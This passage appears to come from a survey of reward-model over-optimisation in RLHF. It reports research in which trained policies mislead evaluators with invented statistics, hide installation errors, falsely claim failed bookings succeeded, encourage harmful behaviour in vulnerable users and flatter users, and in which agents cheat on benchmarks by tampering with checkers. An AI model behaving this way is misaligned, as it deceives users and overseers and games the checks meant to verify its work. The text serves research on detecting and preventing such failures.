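The gold score measures agreement with another reward model, which has faults of its own. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy picked "A sponge" from ten responses, which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. When it chose from 30,000 responses, it picked one about potholes, which is a worse answer but counted as an improvement because its gold score was 0.55.

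Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses any difference between the labels and what people want, as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. Their gold and proxy models also had the same architecture, so the two models' errors may be correlated. They warn that the curves may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate the scorer, which they thought their own models were too weak to do. Stiennon and colleagues' human ratings confirm that quality rises and then falls, but they do not test the exact formulas.

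Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and looked for the missing formula relating the gold score to the amount of data. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score a proxy could reach grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain in gold score were exactly proportional to this square root, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only about 40%.

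Their explanation treats optimisation as picking the best of many random draws. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of n draws is about σ√(2 log n) above average. A KL divergence of K allows a choice among roughly e^K responses, but M comparisons give information about at most 2M of them. The smaller of these two numbers limits the gain. The permitted KL divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and a larger divergence risks over-optimisation.

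The evidence rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, but it is less decisive about the exact shape of the curve. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%. The pattern held when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels. However, Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, rather than training policies, and they did not use human labels.

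### When an accurate reward model teaches slowly

These curves show how far training can push a policy before its true performance declines, but not how quickly it gets there, which Razin and colleagues studied. Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, is the share of pairs it ranks correctly, regardless of the gap between their scores. If the policy's likely responses all get nearly the same score, training barely changes the policy, even if the reward model ranks them correctly.

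Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to one policy's responses to the same prompt. They prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. The bound is proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so reducing the variance a thousandfold raises the bound tenfold. The bound holds for both the proxy reward and the true reward, however accurate the reward model is.

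For example, a policy writes response A half the time, response B half the time, and responses C and D almost never. The true order from best to worst is A, B, C, D.

| Reward model | A | B | C | D | Pairs ranked correctly | Relative push towards A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.51 | 0.50 | −0.90 | −1.00 | 6 of 6 | 1 |
| Inaccurate | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 3 of 6 | 100 |

The policy learns to write A much sooner with the inaccurate model, because that model gives very different scores to the two responses the policy actually writes. The model's mistakes about C and D hardly matter at first, but they could matter later if training makes those responses more common. GRPO would cancel the difference in learning speed here because it divides by the group's standard deviation.

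The same reward model might separate another policy's responses well. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model can be better for one starting policy and worse for another, so ranking reward models without considering the policy can be misleading.

In their main experiment, they trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and again used a large reward model's scores as the true reward. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of responses from the policy and from other models. A sixth proxy ranked responses exactly as the true reward did, but its scores were closer together. Training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the five less accurate proxies. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on one of the proxies raised the true reward more than training on the true reward directly. With longer training, the true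 reward stopped improving sooner under the proxies than under direct training, and sometimes fell.

After one pass, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with the average of variance and overall accuracy. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, and the negative correlation depends partly on including the squeezed one. A second experiment, with publicly available reward models, showed that accuracy still matters. The model with the highest variance produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match.

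The choice of responses used to measure accuracy also matters. The proxy trained only on other models' responses ranked 76% of pairs of such responses correctly, but only 59% of pairs from the policy itself. Razin and colleagues found that reward models that were accurate on other models' responses but much less accurate on the policy's own worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking.

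### KL penalties

A KL penalty limits how much more likely training can make any response. According to *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image generators, if the reward is 0 or 1 and the penalty has weight β, training to the optimum can make no output more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was at the start. With β = 0.5, this factor is 7.4, so an exploit or a good answer that the original policy produced once in a million attempts would remain extremely rare. With the weight of 0.001 used for R1, the limit is e^1000, which is too large to have any practical effect.

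Gao and colleagues found little benefit from the penalty. It made the gold score level off earlier, but at any given KL divergence the score was no higher than without the penalty, so the effect was much like stopping early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) objects more fundamentally that a policy confined to a smaller region is still maximising the wrong reward. It also notes that large-scale training with rule-based rewards has succeeded without the penalty. That is weaker evidence that training on learned rewards can do without it, because learned rewards are usually easier to exploit.

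*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tests a different restraint, a penalty on large gradients. The researchers reasoned that exploits are often narrow peaks in the reward, such as a wrong answer that a judge scores highly because of its particular formatting. The penalty steers training towards regions where small changes to the policy have little effect on the reward. In one test, a small model learned school mathematics from a language-model judge. Without the penalty, the gradients grew sharply just as the policy began to exploit the judge's errors and its true performance collapsed. The penalty prevented this collapse. It also did better than a KL penalty when the reward came from a model of human preferences, although another language model judged that comparison. The paper does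 not show that the method avoids broad regions where the reward is consistently wrong.

### Early stopping

To stop training at the peak, developers need a reference evaluation during the run, because the proxy reward keeps rising past that point. *EvalStop* (2026) tests a rule that automatically stops a run based on its scores on separate evaluations. In simulated workloads that mixed healthy runs with reward-hacking ones, 98% of the runs it flagged were hacking, and it wrongly flagged 1.5% of the healthy ones. Simpler rules, such as stopping at a fixed point or when the training loss levelled off, either stopped far too many healthy runs or caught only half as many hacking ones. The rule has not yet been tested on real training runs, and it depends on evaluations that remain trustworthy as the policy changes. For summaries, developers would have to pay people repeatedly to compare them.

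Even a stopping point that works well on average can be wrong for individual prompts. On the riddle, the gold score was 0.48 with ten responses, −0.34 with 100 and 0.55 with 30,000. With 100, the answer the proxy scored highest was about tornadoes. Early stopping also cannot raise the peak gold score, because that requires a better reward model.

### Ensembles

Averaging several reward models can raise the peak if their errors differ. In McKinney and colleagues' grid world, averaging five networks removed the false peaks that had misled some policies. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain when this works. If J judges have errors of equal variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

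σ² [1/J + ρ (J − 1)/J]

With uncorrelated errors, averaging five judges reduces the error variance to 20% of a single judge's. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges reduce it only to 60%, and a hundred judges only to 50.5%. Language models trained on similar data are likely to share errors, and Afrin and Shihab report that in earlier experiments ensembles often reduced over-optimisation but left shared errors open to exploitation. Ensembles worked better when their members already differed before reward-model training. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports a matching result for trained policies. As an ensemble of unbiased reward models grows, the policy approaches the best achievable true reward, but if the models share a bias, it approaches the best policy for the biased reward.

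In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy learned mathematics from the judgments of several language models. Its reward rose more smoothly than with a single judge. But as with a single judge, accuracy improved at first and then fell while the reward kept rising, because the policy had found wrong answers that the judges collectively rated highly.

Developers can also treat disagreement among reward models as a warning and reduce the reward. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combined this method with a measure of disagreement among human annotators and reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking. The tests were simple decision problems and simulated robots, where researchers know the true reward. Disagreement gives no warning when every judge makes the same error. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges'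 scores alone can never reveal such an error. The scores would be the same if the response deserved them, so detecting the error requires an outside measure of quality.

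## Assistants trained on the approval of evaluators and users

The most heavily overtrained summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment were so bad that any reader would notice. The failure is harder to catch when people's approval rises during training but the answers get no better. This can happen when evaluators lack the time or knowledge to check an answer, or when they cannot see everything the policy does. Reading a sample of the outputs may not reveal the problem, because the reader is likely to miss the same errors.

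### Answers that became more convincing but not more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for this effect in two tasks with known answers. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In the reading task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed every test for the problem (34 tests on average).

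Each reading policy was trained with one of two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of arguments in this task, the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for them. In a pilot study, evaluators mostly wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward matched people's verdicts almost as well as people's verdicts matched each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

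People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 evaluators had the passage and three minutes per answer. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. All of them earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task | Training reward | Change in approval | False positive rate | Evaluators' error rate |
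|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Model of judgments on this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading | Model of general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | Two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

True correctness barely changed. The false positive rates cover only problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so they compare the same problems. The evaluators did not put in less effort after training. On the reading task they used the full three minutes for both policies, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs. A false positive rate measured before training is therefore a poor guide to the rate afterwards, because training can change which mistakes the evaluators see.

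Before training, the reading policy often invented irrelevant evidence or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, it invented statistics that evaluators found authoritative, picked out misleading fragments of the passage and argued consistently for the wrong answer. Programs written after training had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one case, the trained policy's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

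Wen and colleagues also trained policies on true correctness. Those policies became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the wrong answers more convincing.

The researchers also tried to detect wrong outputs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A similar probe had been almost perfect (AUC 0.993) on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but theirs did little better than chance on the new policies.

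### Problems with the reading experiment

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and described what they found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR. The code cut each passage to about 480 tokens before the policy read it, and GPT-4o judged that this left 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward models received no passage, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the policy learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time.

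They then gave the policy and the general reward model the full passage, switched to a newer base model and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the proxy reward. When they shortened the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell. The missing text therefore explains why the policy did not learn to answer correctly, but does not fully explain why accuracy originally fell.

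A version of the post *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* on the forum LessWrong includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that cutting long inputs is common, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to simulate people who have no time to check a long text. Simulating this is reasonable, but the original paper did not mention it and presented the set-up as standard practice. A person with three minutes can also look up at least one quotation, which a reward model without the passage cannot do.

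The programming result has held up better. The experiment's code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read. These limits are unlikely to explain the whole result if they also applied to the comparison run, in which training on all the tests improved correctness. However, the reward in this task came from two tests, so the result is only indirect evidence about learned rewards.

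The experiments support a narrower claim than the paper's title. They show that a policy can learn to be persuasive instead of correct when its reward cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and that its arguments can fool people who have the relevant text in front of them. They do not show how often this happens when the policy and the reward model have the information they need. Chandna and colleagues' results do not settle that question, because they did not repeat the human study or test the task-specific reward model. The evaluators also all had similar skills and only judged answers right or wrong.

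### Evaluators who see only part of the work

More time does not help an evaluator who cannot see what happened, as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what a policy learns in this situation, assuming that the policy observes everything and the evaluator only part of it. In its model, the evaluator forms a belief about what probably happened and prefers the trajectory with the higher expected return under that belief. Given enough comparisons, the reward model learns how good a trajectory looks to the evaluator rather than how good it is.

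For any single trajectory, the evaluator's estimate may be too high or too low. Averaged over a policy's trajectories,

apparent return = true return + average overestimate − average underestimate

Suppose the policy that looks best is not truly the best. Compared with the truly best policy, it has a higher apparent return but a lower true return. By the formula, it must then have a larger average overestimate, a smaller average underestimate, or both. Lang and colleagues, who prove this result, call the first deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. Neither term implies any intention on the policy's part. The proof assumes that events fully determine what the evaluator sees.

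In one example of deceptive inflation, an agent installs software and can hide error messages from the log that the evaluator reads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the installation works half the time. A working installation is worth 6, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −5 because nobody knows to repair it, and doing nothing 0. An empty log could mean a hidden failure or no attempt. If the evaluator thinks an empty log has a 20% chance of meaning a hidden failure, they value it at −1 on average.

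| Behaviour | True average return | Apparent average return |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | −1.0 |

The policy therefore learns to hide errors. Hiding them would stop increasing its reward only if the evaluator believed that more than 80% of empty logs concealed a failure. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the policy behaves would judge it correctly on average, but real evaluators rarely know this.

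In the example of overjustification, a successful installation prints nothing to the log. The agent can add a long report that proves its success, but the user has to read it, which lowers the true reward from 6 to 4. If the evaluator thinks a silent log has only a 50% chance of meaning success, the quiet installation scores 3, so the policy learns to write the report. Greater trust does not solve the problem. If the evaluator believes that silence means success more than two-thirds of the time, a silent log scores higher than the report, but the agent can earn that same score by doing nothing, which also leaves the log silent.

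One remedy is to give the reward model information about what the evaluator could see and probably believed. This led to the best policy in three of four small tests where ordinary training failed, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. The method also requires knowing the evaluator's beliefs, and it can't recover information that is missing from the evaluator's comparisons. In the first example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so no number of comparisons can show how much the evaluator would mind the difference.

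Model judges have the same difficulty when they see only the transcript of an attempt. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that sometimes cheated on benchmark tasks, for example by downloading the hidden answers or tampering with the program that checked the work. A language model that received the task, the transcript and the final result could not reliably tell cheating runs from honest ones. A system that also used the host computer's records was far more accurate on the runs for which it reached a verdict. A transcript may show an agent editing a file, but not whether the scoring program read that file. The test was hard because the tasks were chosen so that inspecting the task files alone could not show whether a run had cheated. The study audited benchmarks, but a judge that supplies a training reward often receives only the task, the transcript and the final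 result too.

### Ratings from users

Companies can also train on the reactions of their users, which are free and arrive constantly. Paid evaluators usually reveal nothing about themselves to the policy, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among them. But users tell a chatbot about themselves, so a policy trained on their reactions can learn to treat different people differently.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with language models playing the users. The researchers trained a small chatbot on these users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings over several rounds. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but its booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when told about the error. The chatbot learned either to say that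 the booking had succeeded, which is deceptive inflation in Lang and colleagues' sense, or to talk the user out of the trip.

In another setting, users described problems such as a temptation to use drugs. The researchers gave 2% of the users backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. These vulnerable users gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour, while the others preferred sound advice. The chatbot learned to encourage the vulnerable users and still give everyone else appropriate answers. It did so even when the backgrounds did not mention gullibility.

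Such behaviour is hard to find by sampling. If a chatbot gave harmful answers to exactly those 2% of users, a random sample of 50 conversations would include no harmful ones 36% of the time. Standard tests do not include these users. On public tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original model.

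Williams and colleagues tried two countermeasures. Adding ordinary safety data improved the chatbot's scores on the public tests but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better, though unevenly. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking instead, which is harder to recognise as a fault.

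These results show that the method can find and exploit a small group of users. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward harmful answers, so the results do not show that real users would do the same. The training method learns directly from good and bad ratings, without a separate reward model.

Meta has trained a chatbot on real users' reactions, with milder results. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a response would receive a heart emoji, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts. But none of those versions had been trained on the score, so the correlation is little evidence of what happens when a chatbot is optimised for the score.

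The researchers then trained chatbots on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on hearts raised the rate at which users sent them by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. Users did send more hearts, so the policy was not merely exploiting errors in the reward model. But its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Its tone became bubblier, and with too much optimisation it began adding farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often send a heart to end a conversation warmly, which may be why farewells scored well. The reward model also tended to penalise appropriate refusals, since people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request.

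### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company saw this as a safety risk as well as an annoyance, partly because many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

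OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI reported no experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of other changes, such as changes to the model's use of memory.

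Several checks missed the problem:

- Offline tests, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- Safety tests that could block a release concentrated on harm by malicious users.
- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Such trials use thumbs ratings, among other measures, so they partly repeated the training signal.
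- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in these hands-on tests.

OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable numbers and released the update. After two days of wider use, the problem was clear. The company changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and on Monday began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let qualitative concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

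Monitoring can catch a problem earlier if the new behaviour changes something easy to count, which flattery does not. *Real time RL for Composer* describes how the software company Cursor trained its coding agent on feedback from live use. The agent learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward did not punish it for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the share of interactions with an edit had fallen and changed the reward.

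### Giving evaluators more information and help

One response is to give evaluators and reward models more of the evidence. Chandna and colleagues' most important change in the reading task was probably supplying the full passage, because accuracy fell back to near chance without it. But the human evaluators already had the passage and still approved many wrong answers in three minutes, so evidence helps only if someone has the time and ability to use it. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many easily collected judgments based on partial views with a few more demanding ones from people who see everything.

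Another response is to have an AI model help the evaluator. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which evaluators knew that a model was usually but not always right. The simple forms of assistance tested had no overall advantage. Showing arguments for both answers improved accuracy when the model was wrong, but researching the answers online made people more confident in the model's answers, even wrong ones. The paper also reanalyses an earlier, more optimistic study and finds that its evaluators had probably done well partly because they had information the models lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

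Average accuracy is a misleading measure of how much assistance helps evaluators. If a model is right 80% of the time, an evaluator who accepts every answer is also right 80% of the time. But this evaluator has a false positive rate of 100%, so the verdicts are useless as a reward. For training, assistance has to help evaluators reject convincing wrong answers.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims with different kinds of AI assistance. When the assistant's verdict was right, most kinds made people more accurate than on their own. A bare list of search results and a debate between models did not, but they also did no harm when the assistant was wrong, possibly because people ignored them. Assistance that pushed people less towards a verdict misled them less, but also made them less likely to use the assistant's correct verdicts. No kind of assistance brought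 people to 100% accuracy, even when the assistant was right.

### Asking for ratings after the outcome

Evaluators can also wait until they know the outcome before giving a rating. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping assistant that had access to the features of three products, which the customer had to ask about. When trained on ratings collected straight after the conversation, the assistant learned to make false claims, such as that a television had 8K resolution. Satisfaction rose during training while the true value of the purchases fell. In the alternative method, a language model simulated what happened after the purchase, and the evaluator, also a language model, was shown this outcome before giving a rating.

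The simulation did not use the assistant's claims, so a false claim could not make the outcome look better. Errors in the simulation would still make the ratings less accurate, but the assistant could not increase those errors by misleading the customer.

Liang and colleagues then tested two assistants with 200 people. The researchers scored each outcome −1 if the customer bought a product that didn't meet their requirement, 0 if they bought nothing, and otherwise by how close the price was to that of the cheapest suitable product.

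| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally right after the conversation, although one of them left people worse off on average than buying nothing. This result, from real people, is the clearest evidence here that later ratings can help. But the task was favourable, because a table of product features showed whether a purchase met the requirement. For medical or career advice, a simulator would have to predict the consequences of the advice, which often nobody can check. The researchers also caution that long chains of cause and effect would need more elaborate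 simulations.

Ratings can also come after the first consequences but before the important ones. In another of Williams and colleagues' settings, simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. The researchers call this set-up unrealistic for most users, but it shows that a short delay may not be enough for ratings to reflect the harm. But Han and colleagues found that very long-term signals, such as whether a user keeps coming back, can be much harder to model than an immediate reaction.

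## Coding agents trained on a reward model instead of tests

In software, a program can often check the outcome. A coding agent receives a description of a bug or a missing feature, reads and edits files in a repository, runs commands and submits a patch (a set of changes to the code). The usual reward is 1 if the patch passes tests that the old code failed, and 0 otherwise. Shum and colleagues trained agents on this reward, on the scores of a reward model called SWE-RM, and on a combination of the two. Because they could measure the results with tests, they could see which properties of a reward model matter for training.

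### When tests are missing or wrong

Most of the work of using tests comes before anyone runs them. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists what each repository requires: installing the right versions of its dependencies, finding the relevant tests, and writing scripts to run them and read the results. Automated pipelines manage this for only a limited share of repositories, and many private or old ones have no thorough tests at all. A learned reward therefore saves the most on repositories for which nobody has built an environment. Where an environment already exists, a learned reward saves little computing. In the paper's training runs, an attempt took 2,308 seconds on average, and scoring it took 41 to 180 seconds, depending on the type of reward.

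Tests can also be wrong. *The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) describes tasks whose instructions refer to private chats the agent cannot read, tests that check something unrelated to the instructions, and tests that require a typo in the output. Faulty tasks were much more common among those the team's model never solved than among those it often solved. Removing the faulty tasks from training improved results on two benchmarks and made little difference on a third.

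Even a correct test gives only a pass or fail, so GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all pass or all fail. For this reason, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had to discard or resample 34% of the groups in one training run with test rewards, described in *Before the Rollout Ends*.

### A reward model built from test results

Shum and colleagues collected over 400,000 attempts by three models at problems from four public collections. They trained SWE-RM, a YES-or-NO classifier with 30 billion parameters, on about 100,000 of these attempts, labelled by test results.

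This method therefore needs tests only to build the reward model, which can then score attempts at problems without tests. The experiments provide little evidence of how well it would do so, because the problems used for reinforcement learning came from two of the four collections that had supplied the reward model's training data.

### Two reward models that picked winners equally well

Developers often test a reward model by best-of-k selection. The agent attempts each problem k times, the reward model picks the attempt it scores highest, and the developers count how many of those attempts are correct. Early in their project, Shum and colleagues compared two reward models, verifiers A and B, that did almost equally well on this test. Verifier A raised the share of solved problems by 4.7 points and verifier B by 4.5.

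The policy trained with A as its reward improved steadily, while training with B was unstable and eventually collapsed. A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's, and its calibration error was about a third as large.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. An agent makes six attempts at one problem, and three succeed. Models X and Y assign the same six scores, but to different attempts. The advantages follow the GRPO formula.

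| Attempt | Actual result | Score from X | Advantage | Score from Y | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0.9 | +1.29 | 0.9 | +1.29 |
| 2 | success | 0.8 | +0.96 | 0.2 | −0.96 |
| 3 | success | 0.7 | +0.64 | 0.1 | −1.29 |
| 4 | failure | 0.3 | −0.64 | 0.8 | +0.96 |
| 5 | failure | 0.2 | −0.96 | 0.7 | +0.64 |
| 6 | failure | 0.1 | −1.29 | 0.3 | −0.64 |

Both models pick attempt 1, so they perform equally well at best-of-six selection. But training uses all six scores, so training with Y reinforces two failures and discourages two successes, and makes failure more likely on average. X correctly ranks all nine pairs of a success and a failure, while Y correctly ranks only three. The example exaggerates the difference between the real models, since an AUC gap of 0.095 means that B misordered about one more pair in every ten than A did.

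### Do AUC and calibration explain the collapse?

Shum and colleagues argue that every misordered pair pushes the policy in the wrong direction and that miscalibrated scores distort the size of the push. This is plausible, but two reward models are too few to establish it. Both learned from 20,000 examples, but A's examples had a higher share of successes, came from more varied agents and covered more collections of problems. The comparison cannot separate the effect of AUC from that of calibration, or rule out that B had a particular weakness that the policy learned to exploit.

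The argument for calibration is the weaker of the two. Shum and colleagues reason that a perfectly calibrated score leaves the average update unbiased. But if a perfectly calibrated score is the same for every attempt, the policy learns nothing from it. And as Yao and colleagues point out, if a scorer overrates every attempt at a problem by the same amount, the training algorithm removes the error when it subtracts the group's average. The errors that harm training are those that differ between attempts at the same problem.

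AUC has a similar limitation, because Shum and colleagues calculated it over pooled attempts at all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Suppose an agent solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and a reward model scores every attempt at the first 0.9 and every attempt at the second 0.1. With equal numbers of attempts at each, this model has an AUC of 0.90 and a calibration error of zero. But it gives successes and failures at the same problem the same score, so every advantage is zero. A better predictor for this kind of training would be how often the model ranks a success above a failure at the same problem.

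A high AUC does not guarantee good selection either. On attempts by the agent Qwen3-Coder-Flash, an older reward model from the SWE-Gym project had an AUC of 0.776, close to SWE-RM's 0.783. But with the older model selecting one of 32 attempts, the agent solved 51.2% of problems, slightly fewer than the 51.6% it solved with a single attempt. With SWE-RM selecting, it solved 62.0%.

### What made a better reward model

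Shum and colleagues varied the training data to see what helped:

- **Amount of data.** Reward models trained on fewer than 5,000 examples sometimes chose worse as the number of attempts grew, because a single overrated failure is enough to spoil the choice, and more attempts make one likelier. Selection improved little beyond 25,000 examples, but the scores kept getting better at separating successes from failures. The calibration error was 0.481 with 500 examples and about a seventh of that with 100,000.
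- **Successes and failures.** Two successes for every failure generally worked best. On attempts by the larger agent Qwen3-Coder-Max, a model trained on four failures per success was slightly better at selection (71.8% against 71.0%), but its calibration error was 0.299 instead of 0.121. One likely reason is that a model trained mostly on failures gives low scores, while this agent solved 67% of problems.
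- **Source of the attempts.** Mixing attempts by the agent itself with attempts by another model gave the highest AUC for both agents. For Qwen3-Coder-Max, though, the agent's own attempts alone gave better calibration and slightly better selection.
- **Context length.** A model that could read 32,000 tokens was able to score only 12.5% of attempts. At 128,000 tokens it could score 99.5%. Extending the limit from 32,000 to 256,000 raised the best-of-32 result from 67.4% to 74.4%.

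A model without such training can miss almost all failures. In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) tested a general model of the same size on 43,445 attempts by a coding agent, and it recognised only 51 of the 14,704 failures. After training on test results, it recognised 64% of the failures and 85% of the successes. Hu and Chong have not yet used the trained model as a training reward. If they did, it would still reward more than a third of failed attempts.

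### Tests, the reward model and both together

For the main experiment, Shum and colleagues trained a policy with 30 billion parameters on four different rewards. It made 16 attempts at each problem, and there was no KL penalty. The combined reward was:

- 1 + score, if the patch passed the tests
- 0 + score, if the agent finished but the patch failed
- −0.5 + score, if the agent did not finish

The score lies between 0 and 1, so a patch that passes always earns at least as much as one that fails. The reward model only affects how attempts with the same test result rank against each other, and how unfinished attempts compare with failed patches. Its influence is greatest when every attempt in a group has the same test result, because its scores then account for all the differences in reward.

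On SWE-bench Verified, the policy trained on tests alone solved 51.8% of problems and the one trained on the combined reward solved 54.8%, a difference of 15 problems out of 500, with one attempt at each. Training on the reward model alone improved the policy quickly at first but ended with a weaker result, which the researchers attribute to errors in the reward model's scores. They also tried a reward model trained on only 5,000 examples, which had poor calibration and a lower AUC. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on four other benchmarks.

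| Training reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

Training with SWE-RM alone worked about as well on these benchmarks as training with tests alone, so the policy had learned something that carried over to other tasks. Training with the poor reward model gave far worse results on all four. Poor calibration was only one of that model's faults, so the result does not show how much calibration matters by itself.

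*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at why a combined reward helps. In its method, the policy compares pairs of its own attempts, with access to a correct patch that it did not have while solving the problem. A passing patch still earns 1, while failed patches receive a bonus or penalty of at most 0.15 that separates better failures from worse ones.

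This raised a 14-billion-parameter policy from 31.0% to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Random bonuses of the same size left it at 30.9%, so the gain came from the comparisons and not just from breaking ties. Ranking only the successful attempts helped less (32.0%), and ranking both kinds was no better than ranking failures alone (33.1%), so the extra information was most useful where every attempt scored zero on the tests.

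*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, also recommends that tests be the main reward for fixing bugs in repositories wherever they exist, with learned scores as a supplement. This advice assumes that the tests are mostly correct.

### What the policy inherits from flawed tests

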